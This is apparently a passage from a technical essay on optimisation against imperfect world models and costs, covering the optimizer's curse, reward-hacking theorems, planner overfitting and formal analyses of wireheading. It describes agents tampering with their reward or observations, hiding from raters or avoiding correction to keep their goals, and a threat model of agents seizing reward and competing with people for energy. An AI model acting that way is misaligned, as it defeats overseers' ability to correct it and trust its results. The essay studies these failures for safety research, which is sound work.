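Other premises concern agents far more capable than any of today's planners with learned world models, such as Byrnes's inventor of new technologies or an agent that understands people well enough to manipulate them. Small experiments provide better evidence that such agents could exploit their cost functions than that they would not. If a simple planner exploits its cost function, the mechanism is real, though in a more powerful system the damage could be larger, or designers might have fixed the flaw by then. But a simple planner may fail to do so only because its search was too short or it had too few actions available.

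LeCun's optimism has premises of the same kind. He expects progress to be gradual enough for each generation of agents to reveal the flaws that matter in the next. The record of past technologies partly supports this, and he has compared worrying about superhuman AI now to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. But aircraft don't make plans to get past their inspectors, so the history of aviation can't settle whether a capable agent would, which is the point in dispute.

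LeCun and Byrnes draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. LeCun has argued that debating the safety of human-level AI is premature until someone has a halfway credible design for it. Byrnes compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species. He thinks anyone who proposed doing that should stop all other work on it until they had solved how to make the species care about humans, because that problem could take a long time even with plenty of trial and error, and the rest of the design might be finished first.

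## What theorems say about optimising against an imperfect model or cost

Byrnes's claim that a planner's search favours errors applies whenever someone picks the best-looking of many uncertain options, with or without neural networks, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Researchers have also proved when an imperfect model or cost must rank two courses of action in the wrong order, and how much an agent can lose as a result. Most of this work uses rewards instead of costs, so in this section a higher value is better.

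### The optimizer's curse

Even if estimation errors average zero, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, because its value is likely to have been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse.

The more plans a planner compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one that looks best. If all plans are equally good and the prediction errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the best-looking of 10 plans looks better than it is by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. The figure is about 2.5 for 100 plans, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. The last figure is only a rough guide for *LeWorldModel*'s planner, which compares 9,000 candidates, because most of the later candidates are variations on earlier ones and share their errors.

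When all plans are equally good, an agent that chooses an overestimated one loses nothing, though it expects too much from the plan. When plans differ a great deal, the curse almost disappears. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the same paper gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With no spacing, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the decision-maker picks each option a third of the time. With a spacing of one standard deviation, the disappointment falls to 0.54 and the chance of picking the best option rises to 73%. With a spacing of three, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The coffee robot is therefore unlikely to confuse a clear doorway with a closed one, but it may well be wrong about which of a thousand similar routes is best.

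Planning usually falls between these extremes. Suppose that the true values of 10,000 plans and the errors in estimating them both follow a standard normal distribution. The best-looking plan will appear about 5.4 standard deviations better than average but will really be about 2.7 better. Half of its apparent advantage is error, but the search was still well worth doing. This result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare, and would not hold for the rare but enormous errors that Byrnes has in mind.

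Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with "disciplined skepticism", using Bayesian statistics to pull it towards what one would have expected beforehand. If all estimates are equally reliable, this lowers the value the planner expects without changing its choice. If some are less reliable than others, the choice can change too. Say plan A looks 3 units better than average and plan B 4 units better, but the model's training data included many situations like A and hardly any like B. A planner might keep three-quarters of A's advantage and one-quarter of B's, leaving 2.25 units against 1, and so choose A. This requires a world model whose predictions come with estimates of their reliability.

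The curse also undermines a common way of checking plans. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reports that 53 of 55 papers sampled from the journal *Management Science* used a model fitted to data to estimate the benefits of decision rules derived from data. This method tends to overstate the benefits, and the paper shows, by mathematical analysis and in a simulation of matching refugees to places, that it can indicate large benefits that don't exist. A low predicted cost is likewise poor evidence that a planner's chosen plan is safe, because the planner selected the plan for its low predicted cost.

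### When a model puts two policies in the wrong order

The optimizer's curse concerns how good a chosen plan looks. A more basic matter is whether the model puts plans in the right order, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, gives this a formal definition. Let T be the real transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and let T′ be the learned one. Let J be the value of a policy, the discounted total reward it can expect. The two models are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

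J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In reality π is better than π′, but the learned model ranks π′ higher, so an agent that relies on the model will choose π′.

This definition allows for a wrong model that does no damage. Such a model might score a good policy and a slightly better one as equal, but never reverse the order of a pair. The main theorem rules this out for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy that can be made from it by small enough changes to its action probabilities. Any two transition models either rank all the policies in such a set identically or put at least one pair in opposite orders, unless one of the models gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless for planning.

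The proof looks at gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy raises its value fastest. Suppose the coffee robot's policy has two adjustable parts: the probability x that it puts a lid on the mug, and the probability y that it cuts the corner by the sofa. In reality, raising x by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the policy's value, and raising y by 0.1 takes away 0.01. The learned model is right about the lid but predicts that cutting the corner adds 0.01. The two gradients are then

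real: (1, −0.1) and model: (1, 0.1)

The gradients of the policy's value under the model and its true value point in nearly the same direction. Raising y alone increases the value under the model but lowers the true value, so the policies before and after this change are an exploitable pair. Whenever two gradients point in different directions, however slightly, some change raises one value and lowers the other.

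The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way at every policy in the open set. For this case the proof uses the formula for the values of all states under a policy,

V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

where P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, R the expected rewards, and I is the identity matrix. It follows that the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. Functions of this kind are rigid: if the gradients line up throughout a small region, they line up everywhere. The two models then rank all policies in the same order.

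The theorem also covers the set of policies within any fixed margin ε of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. The misranked pairs are therefore not limited to bad policies that no competent agent would consider. If every policy in a set is truly within ε of the best, confusing two of them lowers performance by at most ε. This bound does not hold if the policies are near the best only by the model's estimate.

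Finite sets of policies are different, and they matter because a planner compares a finite number of candidates. Whether a model misranks any of them depends on which candidates they are. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives no general condition under which a finite set allows a model to be wrong about the ranking without ever reversing it, and it includes a counterexample to the most natural condition. All models rank the counterexample's three policies in the same order, so it rules out a reassuring theorem but doesn't show that finite sets are dangerous.

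### The parallel theorem for rewards

Four years earlier, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a matching result for costs and rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable if some policy π is better than another policy π′ according to the first and worse according to the second. One is the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and the other is the proxy that the agent optimises. The definition has the same form as exploitability, except that it compares two rewards in one world rather than one reward in two worlds.

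Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the robot is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it than another while being worse for the owner.

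Ignoring small differences in value can also be harmless or harmful. A proxy reward of 1 per room works if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy fails because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

These safe proxies exist because the robot has only eight options, and they disappear once it can act at random. Under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that on any set of policies containing an open set, a proxy that distinguishes between policies is hackable unless it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Many training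 methods adjust the probabilities of actions, so the policies they search through form such a set.

This result bears on LeCun's claim that guardrail objectives can make an agent safe by construction. If what the designers want can be written as a reward on states and actions, a hand-written intrinsic cost is a proxy for that reward. Unless the two rank every pair of behaviours the same way, some change in behaviour lowers the cost while also reducing the reward. Replacing a guardrail cost with a hard limit rules out some bad behaviour, but the theorem still applies to the choices that remain. Skalse and colleagues also conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning or carrying coffee, will always be hackable as a proxy for everything people care about. They recommend limiting the policies an agent can adopt, limiting how hard it optimises, or testing the resulting policy before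 using it. LeCun also plans to test his agents, and neither theorem undermines that part of his argument.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor identical to the true reward in how it ranks policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this result needs one more condition, which rules out sets of policies that differ along only a single line. The proof doesn't show designers how to find such a proxy, because it starts from the true reward, which they are unable to write down.

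### Why exploitation reduces to hacking but not the reverse

The two theorems are connected. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how to turn any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking. Let F^π be the list of how often policy π visits each combination of state and action in the real world, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these visits multiplied by their rewards. Now suppose that a wrong model leads an agent to prefer π′ to a better policy π. Define a new reward as the difference in visits:

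R′ = F^π′ − F^π

R′ rewards the agent for doing whatever π′ does more often than π. Under R′ and the real dynamics, π′ scores higher than π by ‖F^π′ − F^π‖², which is always positive. So an agent with a perfect model and the reward R′ would make the same wrong choice.

In the wet kitchen, for example, a robot will prefer the fast turn if its model predicts no skidding, or if its model predicts the skid perfectly but it is rewarded for turning fast. An engineer who sees only the choice can't tell which fault caused it, and has to compare the predicted states with the actual ones to find out. The construction reproduces the robot's preference between two policies, not its whole ranking, so it doesn't show that every wrong model is equivalent to some wrong reward.

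The reverse fails because some costs don't depend on what happens in the world. Suppose the designers want a robot to be silent and reward it at each step for silence, while a second reward function rewards it for beeping. This pair of reward functions is hackable. But under the designers' reward, silence is the better policy whatever the world is like, so no error in the world model could make beeping look better. Some bad behaviour therefore doesn't come from errors in the world model, and better predictions won't fix it.

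### The simulation lemma and the safe horizon

Since almost every imperfect model misranks something, the useful question is how badly. The basic tool is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in research on exploration. It limits the difference between a policy's value in a model and its value in reality. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model has them right. Let δ be the model error, the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest value a policy can have. The lemma in its original form is then

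|V − V̂| ≤ h(h − 1)δ

where V is the real value and V̂ the value in the model. The error can grow with the square of the horizon, because a wrong turn early on affects every later step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this is often far too pessimistic. With a horizon of 100 steps and a model error of 0.05, the original lemma allows an error of 495, although no policy can have a value above 100. The standard proof lets the model misplace a fresh 5% of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the share of probability on which model and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound is

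|V − V̂| ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

For the same example, this bound gives 83, which is still most of the possible range. Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches the bound, so no formula based on the same quantities can be tighter. They also note that the best policy in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice this error.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the bound around and asks how far ahead an agent can look for a given model error. It first relaxes the definition. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each: in reality π is better by more than ε, and in the model π′ is better by more than ε. Adding these two gaps shows that the model's errors about the two policies must total more than 2ε. If the simulation lemma limits each error to ε or less, that is impossible. Solving for the horizon gives the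 safe horizon,

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

As long as the effective horizon is no longer than H, no set of policies is ε-exploitable.

If the tolerance is ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in a single step, then with a model error of 0.01 the square root is √400 = 20 and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. With an error of 0.05, the safe horizon is about 5.5 steps. For this tolerance the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so a horizon ten times as long requires a model roughly a hundred times as accurate. A horizon of 100 steps would require an error of about 0.0001.

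A small example shows that the formula can't be improved. A robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright and nothing once it has fallen. One gait never fails, the other has a 1% chance of a fall at each step, and the model swaps the two. At a horizon of 11, the safe gait is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the model undervalues the safe gait by exactly 1 and overvalues the risky one by exactly 1. Both errors grow with a longer horizon.

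"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. If the second gait instead fails 1.4% of the time in reality, and the model's failure rates are 0.5% for the first gait and 0.4% for the second, the model's errors are still no larger than 0.01. The robot chooses the second gait because it is better by 0.1 in the model, but in reality it is worse by 1.35. This isn't 1-exploitation under the definition, because the second gait's advantage in the model is slight. For a designer who cares about actual losses, the relevant limit is Lobel and Parr's, which is twice the value error, or 2 here.

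### Planner overfitting

A long planning horizon can also hurt in practice. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) found in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent that has estimated its model from a small amount of data often gets better results by planning over a shorter horizon than the one that matters. For example, an agent that has to do well over 100 steps may do better if it plans fewer than 100 steps ahead.

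A planner can overfit an imperfect model of the world, much as a flexible statistical model can fit accidents in its data. If the planner maximises only the next reward, the same policy is best under every model. As the horizon grows, more policies could be best under some model, so the planner has more ways to choose one that suits its model's errors. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, the number of policies that could be best rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible.

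Jiang and colleagues proved a bound that shows the trade-off. Write h for the planning horizon and h_true for the one that matters, R for the largest reward, n for the number of samples of each state and action, S and A for the numbers of states and actions, and N for the number of policies that could be best at horizon h. With probability at least 1 − p,

loss ≤ R(h_true − h) + 2Rh² √( ln(2·S·A·N/p) / 2n )

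The first term is the loss from planning over a limited horizon h, and it falls as h grows. The second is the loss from relying on an imperfect model, and it rises with the square of h. More data shrinks only the second term, so the best horizon grows with the amount of data.

To test this, they generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agents learned their models from 5 to 50 short recordings of random behaviour. On average, the best discount factor for planning was well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose with more data. They found the same pattern in a tree-search planner that had an accurate simulator but could try only a limited number of simulated futures. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth grew as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

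Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the term planner overfitting for behaviour that an agent has tuned to its model's errors. They generalised the trade-off to any restriction on the policies a planner may choose. The planner's loss is at most the value it gives up by excluding better policies, plus twice the model's largest error in estimating the value of any policy in the restricted set. A designer can restrict the set by shortening the horizon, by using simpler policies, or by having the agent plan as though it will sometimes act at random. Planning for random actions gives the agent less reason to choose a plan that works only if every prediction is exactly right.

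These bounds predict the direction of an effect better than its size. When Arumugam and colleagues put numbers into Jiang's formula for similar random problems, it gave the shortest possible horizon as best with fewer than 50,000 samples of each transition, and the full horizon as best above 900,000. In the actual experiments, intermediate horizons worked best with a few dozen recordings of ten steps each.

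Shortening the horizon isn't a general safety measure either. A robot that looks five steps ahead cannot account for a spill on the tenth step, and LeCun added a critic to his design to supply foresight. A short horizon can even make a flawed cost worse. *Order-Consistent Latent Geometry for Reliable Short-Horizon Planning in World Models* (Wu, Fan and Zhang, 2026) proves that when a planner's task cost is the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal, that cost can favour a step in the wrong direction even if every prediction is perfect.

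The problem arises when the path to the goal makes a sharp turn in latent space. Suppose the robot has to go 0.3 units along one corridor to a junction and then 1 unit along another to the goal, and the encoder has placed the corridors at an angle of 60 degrees. Moving 0.1 forward leaves 1.2 units to travel, while moving 0.1 back leaves 1.4. But the squared straight-line distance to the goal is 0.84 after the forward step and 0.76 after the backward one, so the planner moves the robot away from the junction. This happens whenever the angle is less than 90 degrees and the robot is close enough to the turn.

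Wu and colleagues tested this on a map with six corridors meeting at one point. When the latent space placed the corridors like the spokes of a wheel, 60 degrees apart, a planner that looked 0.05 units ahead reached its goal in 60% of trials. Looking 0.3 units ahead raised this to about 80%, because the planner's lookahead more often extended past the turn. When the corridors lay at right angles or opposite each other in three dimensions, the planner always succeeded. The result applies to paths that must pass through a single point, and a robot in an open room might avoid the trap. Designers still face a conflict, since a longer horizon helps with this error in the cost but makes errors in the model more harmful.

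### How far the results reach

The two inevitability theorems and the safe-horizon result cover problems with a finite number of states and actions, in which the agent always knows the current state. Neither condition holds for a household robot. Other researchers have extended parts of the theory to continuous latent states. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds that a small error at each step can produce an error in the predicted total reward that grows with the square of the number of steps. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) covers the kind of model that LeCun proposes and gives a limit on planning error, part of which grows in proportion to the number of steps. Both results are upper limits on error, so they don't prove that exploitation is inevitable in such systems.

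The model error δ is also hard to use outside small examples. It is the worst error over all states and actions, so a large error in one situation is enough to make the guarantee useless. If the coffee robot's model is nearly perfect except that it never predicts a skid on a wet floor, δ is close to 1 and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 falls to about 2 steps, even if the floor is almost never wet. δ also ignores how far a predicted state is from the real one. A model that predicts a single future and places the mug a millimetre from where it ends up has assigned all its probability to the wrong state. To avoid this, engineers would first have to group similar states together, and δ would then depend on the grouping they chose.

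Many misrankings are also too small to matter. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example with two actions, which reach a goal with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 − ε/2. However small ε is, a model error of size ε is enough to make the worse action look better, but the agent then loses only ε/2 of the reward for reaching the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares its limits with the actual disagreement in a problem with three states, where a policy can earn at most 10. For one pair of models, the formula allowed a disagreement of 8.79, and the largest one present was 0.66. For another pair, the figures were 8.52 and 4.35. A third model had an error of 0.14 but still put all the policies compared in the right order. Whether a loss of a given size is harmful depends on what the reward stands for, since a half-percent chance of serving lukewarm coffee matters much less than a half-percent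 chance of scalding a child.

An agent may never find the policies that a proxy misranks. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a proxy as hackable even if no search would reach any of the policies it misranks. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward doesn't account for policies that solve climate change, but the robot won't discover one while learning to wash dishes. Experiments with planners have measured how often the search reaches harmful errors.

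The robot with the lid shows why the amount of optimisation matters. If it follows its model's gradient, nearly all of its early changes make it use the lid more often, and its real performance improves despite the model's mistake about the corner. Once it always uses the lid, it can raise the predicted value only by cutting the corner more often, which makes its real performance worse. Its designers would have done best to stop the optimisation at that point, but they couldn't have identified it from the predicted values.

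## Formal analyses of agents that can interfere with their own cost signal

The theorems on misranked policies assume that the agent can't interfere with its cost function. In a real robot, a computer calculates the cost from sensor readings, and a capable robot might be able to tamper with both the computer and the sensors. It could then lower its cost without doing its task. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains and neglected to eat. Whether a planner would wirehead depends largely on how it scores the futures it predicts.

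### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined ideal agents with unlimited computing power and a "delusion box" between the world and their senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, and the program can replace the true observation with any other.

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), since a world without a box might pay the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

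P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects half the maximum reward from honest work needs to be only about 67% sure that the box exists.

Two other agents also use the box. A goal-seeking agent uses it to fake the observations that signal success if this is quicker than achieving the goal, and a prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its observations monotonous and therefore easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because the box's output tells it nothing new about the world.

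Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, a reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box receives the maximum reward as long as its program stays intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. They argued for most of these results informally rather than proving them as theorems.

### Present costs and future cost signals

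The reinforcement learning agent uses the box because it scores possible futures by the reward signal it predicts it will receive. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should instead score them with its current reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows when this removes the incentive to tamper.

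In terms of costs, let C_now be the agent's cost function when it plans and C_t the function it will have at step t, which may have changed by then. A signal-predicting agent minimises

C₁(s[1]) + C₂(s[2]) + … + C_T(s[T])

and a present-cost agent minimises

C_now(s[1]) + C_now(s[2]) + … + C_now(s[T])

Everitt and colleagues draw each agent design as a diagram in which arrows show what can influence what. An agent can have an incentive to tamper with something only if a path of arrows leads from one of the agent's actions, through that thing, to the reward the agent optimises. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible influence.

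### Tampering with the cost function

Suppose the coffee robot can edit its cost function so that it always returns zero. A signal-predicting robot makes the edit because it predicts a long run of zeros afterward. A present-cost robot predicts that the edit would leave the machine idle and the mug on the counter. Its present cost function assigns that outcome a high cost, so the robot delivers the coffee instead.

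However, a present-cost agent may protect a bad cost function as well as a good one. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid world where the designers want the agent to collect diamonds but have mistakenly rewarded it for rocks. If the agent walks past its user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that change the rewards directly. Three designs behave differently:

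- A signal-predicting agent sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds both to +1 and collects everything.
- A present-cost agent that takes future changes of goal into account avoids the user, because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. It leaves the tiles alone for the same reason.
- A present-cost agent that plans as though its goal will never change has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

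The last design gives the intended result here, but it would do nothing to protect a good cost function from an accident.

The guarantee for this design also requires that the cost function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that it score states of the world rather than its own future settings. The first condition fails if people or other machines can inspect the function, since the agent could then gain by changing it to look more cooperative. For the design that anticipates changes, the guarantee further requires that the function carry no information about what will happen next.

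Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016) had earlier proved a similar result for agents that can modify themselves. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, self-modification is harmless if the agent evaluates futures with its current utility function, but dangerous for a "hedonistic" agent, which evaluates them with its future one. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification may modify itself out of indifference.

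### Tampering with the training of a learned cost

Many agents learn their cost from human feedback. Suppose the household rates the coffee robot every evening, and the robot trains its cost function on the ratings. A signal-predicting robot gains by entering top ratings itself, because the retrained function will then return low costs whatever the robot does. A present-cost robot that anticipates retraining may hide from the raters to keep its current cost function. If it plans as though no retraining will happen, it has no reason to influence the ratings, but also none to seek them.

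Everitt and colleagues discuss two designs that let a robot prepare for feedback without gaining from false feedback. In one, the robot tries to satisfy the household's real preferences and treats ratings only as evidence about them. It learns nothing from ratings it wrote itself, so it has no use for them. But the designers must specify how ratings relate to preferences, and if they get this wrong, the robot may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It might also interrogate people to learn more. In the other design, the robot minimises the cost function that the household would have taught it if the robot had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The designers then don't have to specify how ratings relate to preferences, but the robot may ignore a genuine correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy.

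### Tampering with the observations

An agent can also leave its cost function unchanged but feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Scoring plans with the present cost function does not prevent this if the function takes observations as input, because it assigns a fake arrival the same low cost as a real one. A car that scores plans this way would exploit the bug, as would a car that predicts its future cost signal.

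In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed calculating an agent's utility from its model of the world. The agent infers the state of the world from everything it has observed and done, then scores that state. If it fooled its own sensors, it would be less certain of the real state and so less able to improve it.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can see a switch that takes a random position every four steps and stays put in between. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the switch's next position. An agent that watches the switch is right three times out of four with certainty and half the time on the fourth, for an average of

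(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875

An agent that replaces its observations with fakes earns 0.5 in the long run, so it does better to keep watching.

This proposal has limits. Hibbard demonstrated it with two examples and did not prove it for a general class of agents. In a fully predictable world, an agent with a perfect model gains nothing by continuing to observe. The designers must also describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and the description has to match something in that model. Hibbard's later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that an inaccurate model can cause much simpler disasters, such as an agent shooting itself while drying its hair because it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

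Everitt and colleagues found another problem, which matters when a cost function reads latent states. Suppose a world model represents 90% confidence that the mug is on the table as (0.9, 0.1), but after retraining represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed cost function that reads these numbers would then favour the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may try to stop its world model from being retrained.

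### What an immutable cost would prevent

None of these papers analyses LeCun's design, so the following is an application of their results to it.

LeCun's planner resembles a present-cost agent because it applies the intrinsic cost to states that the world model predicts. If the coffee robot considered rewiring its cost module, its current intrinsic cost would score the predicted future, in which the mug is still on the counter. The planner would therefore have no motive to rewire the module even if it could. Making the module immutable prevents the rewiring, which is useful if some other part of the agent supplies a motive.

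The planner also chooses a whole sequence of actions as though it will carry them all out, so this part of the design gives the robot no reason to resist a new cost function. The off switch can still affect the robot's choices, because the world model can predict that being switched off changes what its actions achieve.

The critic can give the agent a motive to interfere with its cost signal, because it learns to predict that signal using the intrinsic costs recorded in memory as training data. Suppose a tea towel falls over the robot's camera. The intrinsic cost module detects no spills or unhappy faces, and the memory records low costs. The critic may learn that a towel near the camera predicts low costs, and the planner may then start fetching towels to cover the camera. Making the intrinsic cost function immutable does not prevent this, because the behaviour arises without any change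 to that function.

The agent could also interfere with its cost signal through the weights on the intrinsic cost terms, because the configurator can change them. If the recorded costs fall whenever the configurator reduces the weight on human pain, the critic may learn to assign lower costs to situations in which that happens. Designers could prevent this by rescoring the remembered states with a standard set of weights before training the critic. Rescoring would not correct the memories from the afternoon under the towel, because those remembered states are themselves wrong.

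Tampering with observations can work even without a critic. *LeWorldModel* learns to predict the latent state that its encoder will compute from the next camera image. If the robot holds up to its camera a photograph of the mug on the living-room table, an accurate model will predict a latent state close to the goal. The task cost will then be close to zero, even though the planner's prediction is correct and its cost function is intact. Byrnes's agent that makes films to satisfy its own classifier is a related case.

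Hibbard's approach would require a latent state that still represents the real mug on the counter behind the photograph. *LeWorldModel*'s encoder processes one image at a time, so it can't represent the hidden mug. LeCun's full design might, since its world model is also supposed to estimate what the sensors miss. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations encourages it to keep track of a hidden fact only if later observations might reveal it. The robot will eventually lower the photograph, so this training would give the model some incentive to keep representing the mug.

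### Scoring with present values in practice

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses present-cost scoring to filter the experiences an agent learns from. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the agent simulates two short training runs, one with the experience and one without it. The agent then scores the two resulting policies with its present reward model and value function, and discards the experience if including it gives a lower score.

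They tested the filter in four grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks. Ordinary learning agents exploited the flaws the researchers had planted, while the filtered agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs initial data that contain no exploits. Without such data, it did no better than ordinary training. If the reward model has already learned to reward an exploit, the filter lets it through. A similar filter on the memory of LeCun's agent might keep the critic from learning about the towel, if the world model could distinguish a covered camera from an uncovered one on a quiet afternoon.

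One test shows why that condition matters. An agent waters tomatoes, but if it steps into a bucket, every square looks to it like a watered tomato. The filter worked only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

Opryshko and colleagues also tried removing the filter and freezing the reward model after its initial training. Of their tests, this is the closest to an immutable cost with a learned critic. This setup matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but it failed where the frozen model contained errors. In one run with a simulated walking robot, the predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while real performance collapsed.

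### Whether advanced agents would take over their reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) drew a more alarming conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera that sends the number to an agent as its reward. From the agent's experience, the reward could depend on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is true by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The high reward that follows confirms that the reward depends on what the camera sees.

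From then on, the agent's goal is to keep a 1 in the camera's view forever. Cohen and Hutter argue in their account for The Decoder that more energy could always reduce the risk of damage to the camera, so the agent would compete with people for "every joule of usable energy on Earth".

The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, decides rationally what is worth learning, and has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. It also assumes that the agent loses little by running the test and has enough freedom to intervene. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that this last assumption fails for an AI restricted to simple actions. The catastrophic conclusion also requires that the agent be able to defeat people who try to stop it.

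Later work has extended the argument. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, an agent that can rewire its reward to stay at the maximum does better by doing so than by any course of action without tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even the possibility of tampering later would give an agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now. Such an agent might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion.

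A well-known objection is that training with rewards need not produce an agent that seeks reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that capable trained policies will be "reward optimizers", which it defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A later note limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a world model, so the objection doesn't cover a planner that explicitly searches for low predicted costs.

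The argument also doesn't apply to such a planner if its cost is a fixed function of the real state of the world and it doesn't have to learn what its reward depends on. In LeCun's design, this would protect the intrinsic cost only to the extent that the latent states are accurate, and would not protect the critic. The fight for energy also requires an agent that gives weight to costs in the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost 500 steps away counts for less than 1% as much as the same cost now, so a critic with that discount would give the robot little reason to build a fortress.

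*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives conditions under which an agent earns more reward by manipulating a measurement than by doing the task. It also finds that existing language models inflate their own grades when those grades determine their reward.

### Tampering that doesn't pay

Formal analyses of incentives describe what the best policy would do, and a learning agent may do something else. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward modelled on hunger, which resembles the battery term in LeCun's intrinsic cost. The agent has three needs that grow over time, and it earns a reward for reducing them. If D is the sum of the squared needs, the rewards over an episode add up to

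(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Each need started at 0.5, so D₀ was 0.75 and tampering could earn no more than that. The agent received a separate reward for completing its task, which was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Metoyer also gave some agents an action that reset all their needs to zero. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and then completing the task.

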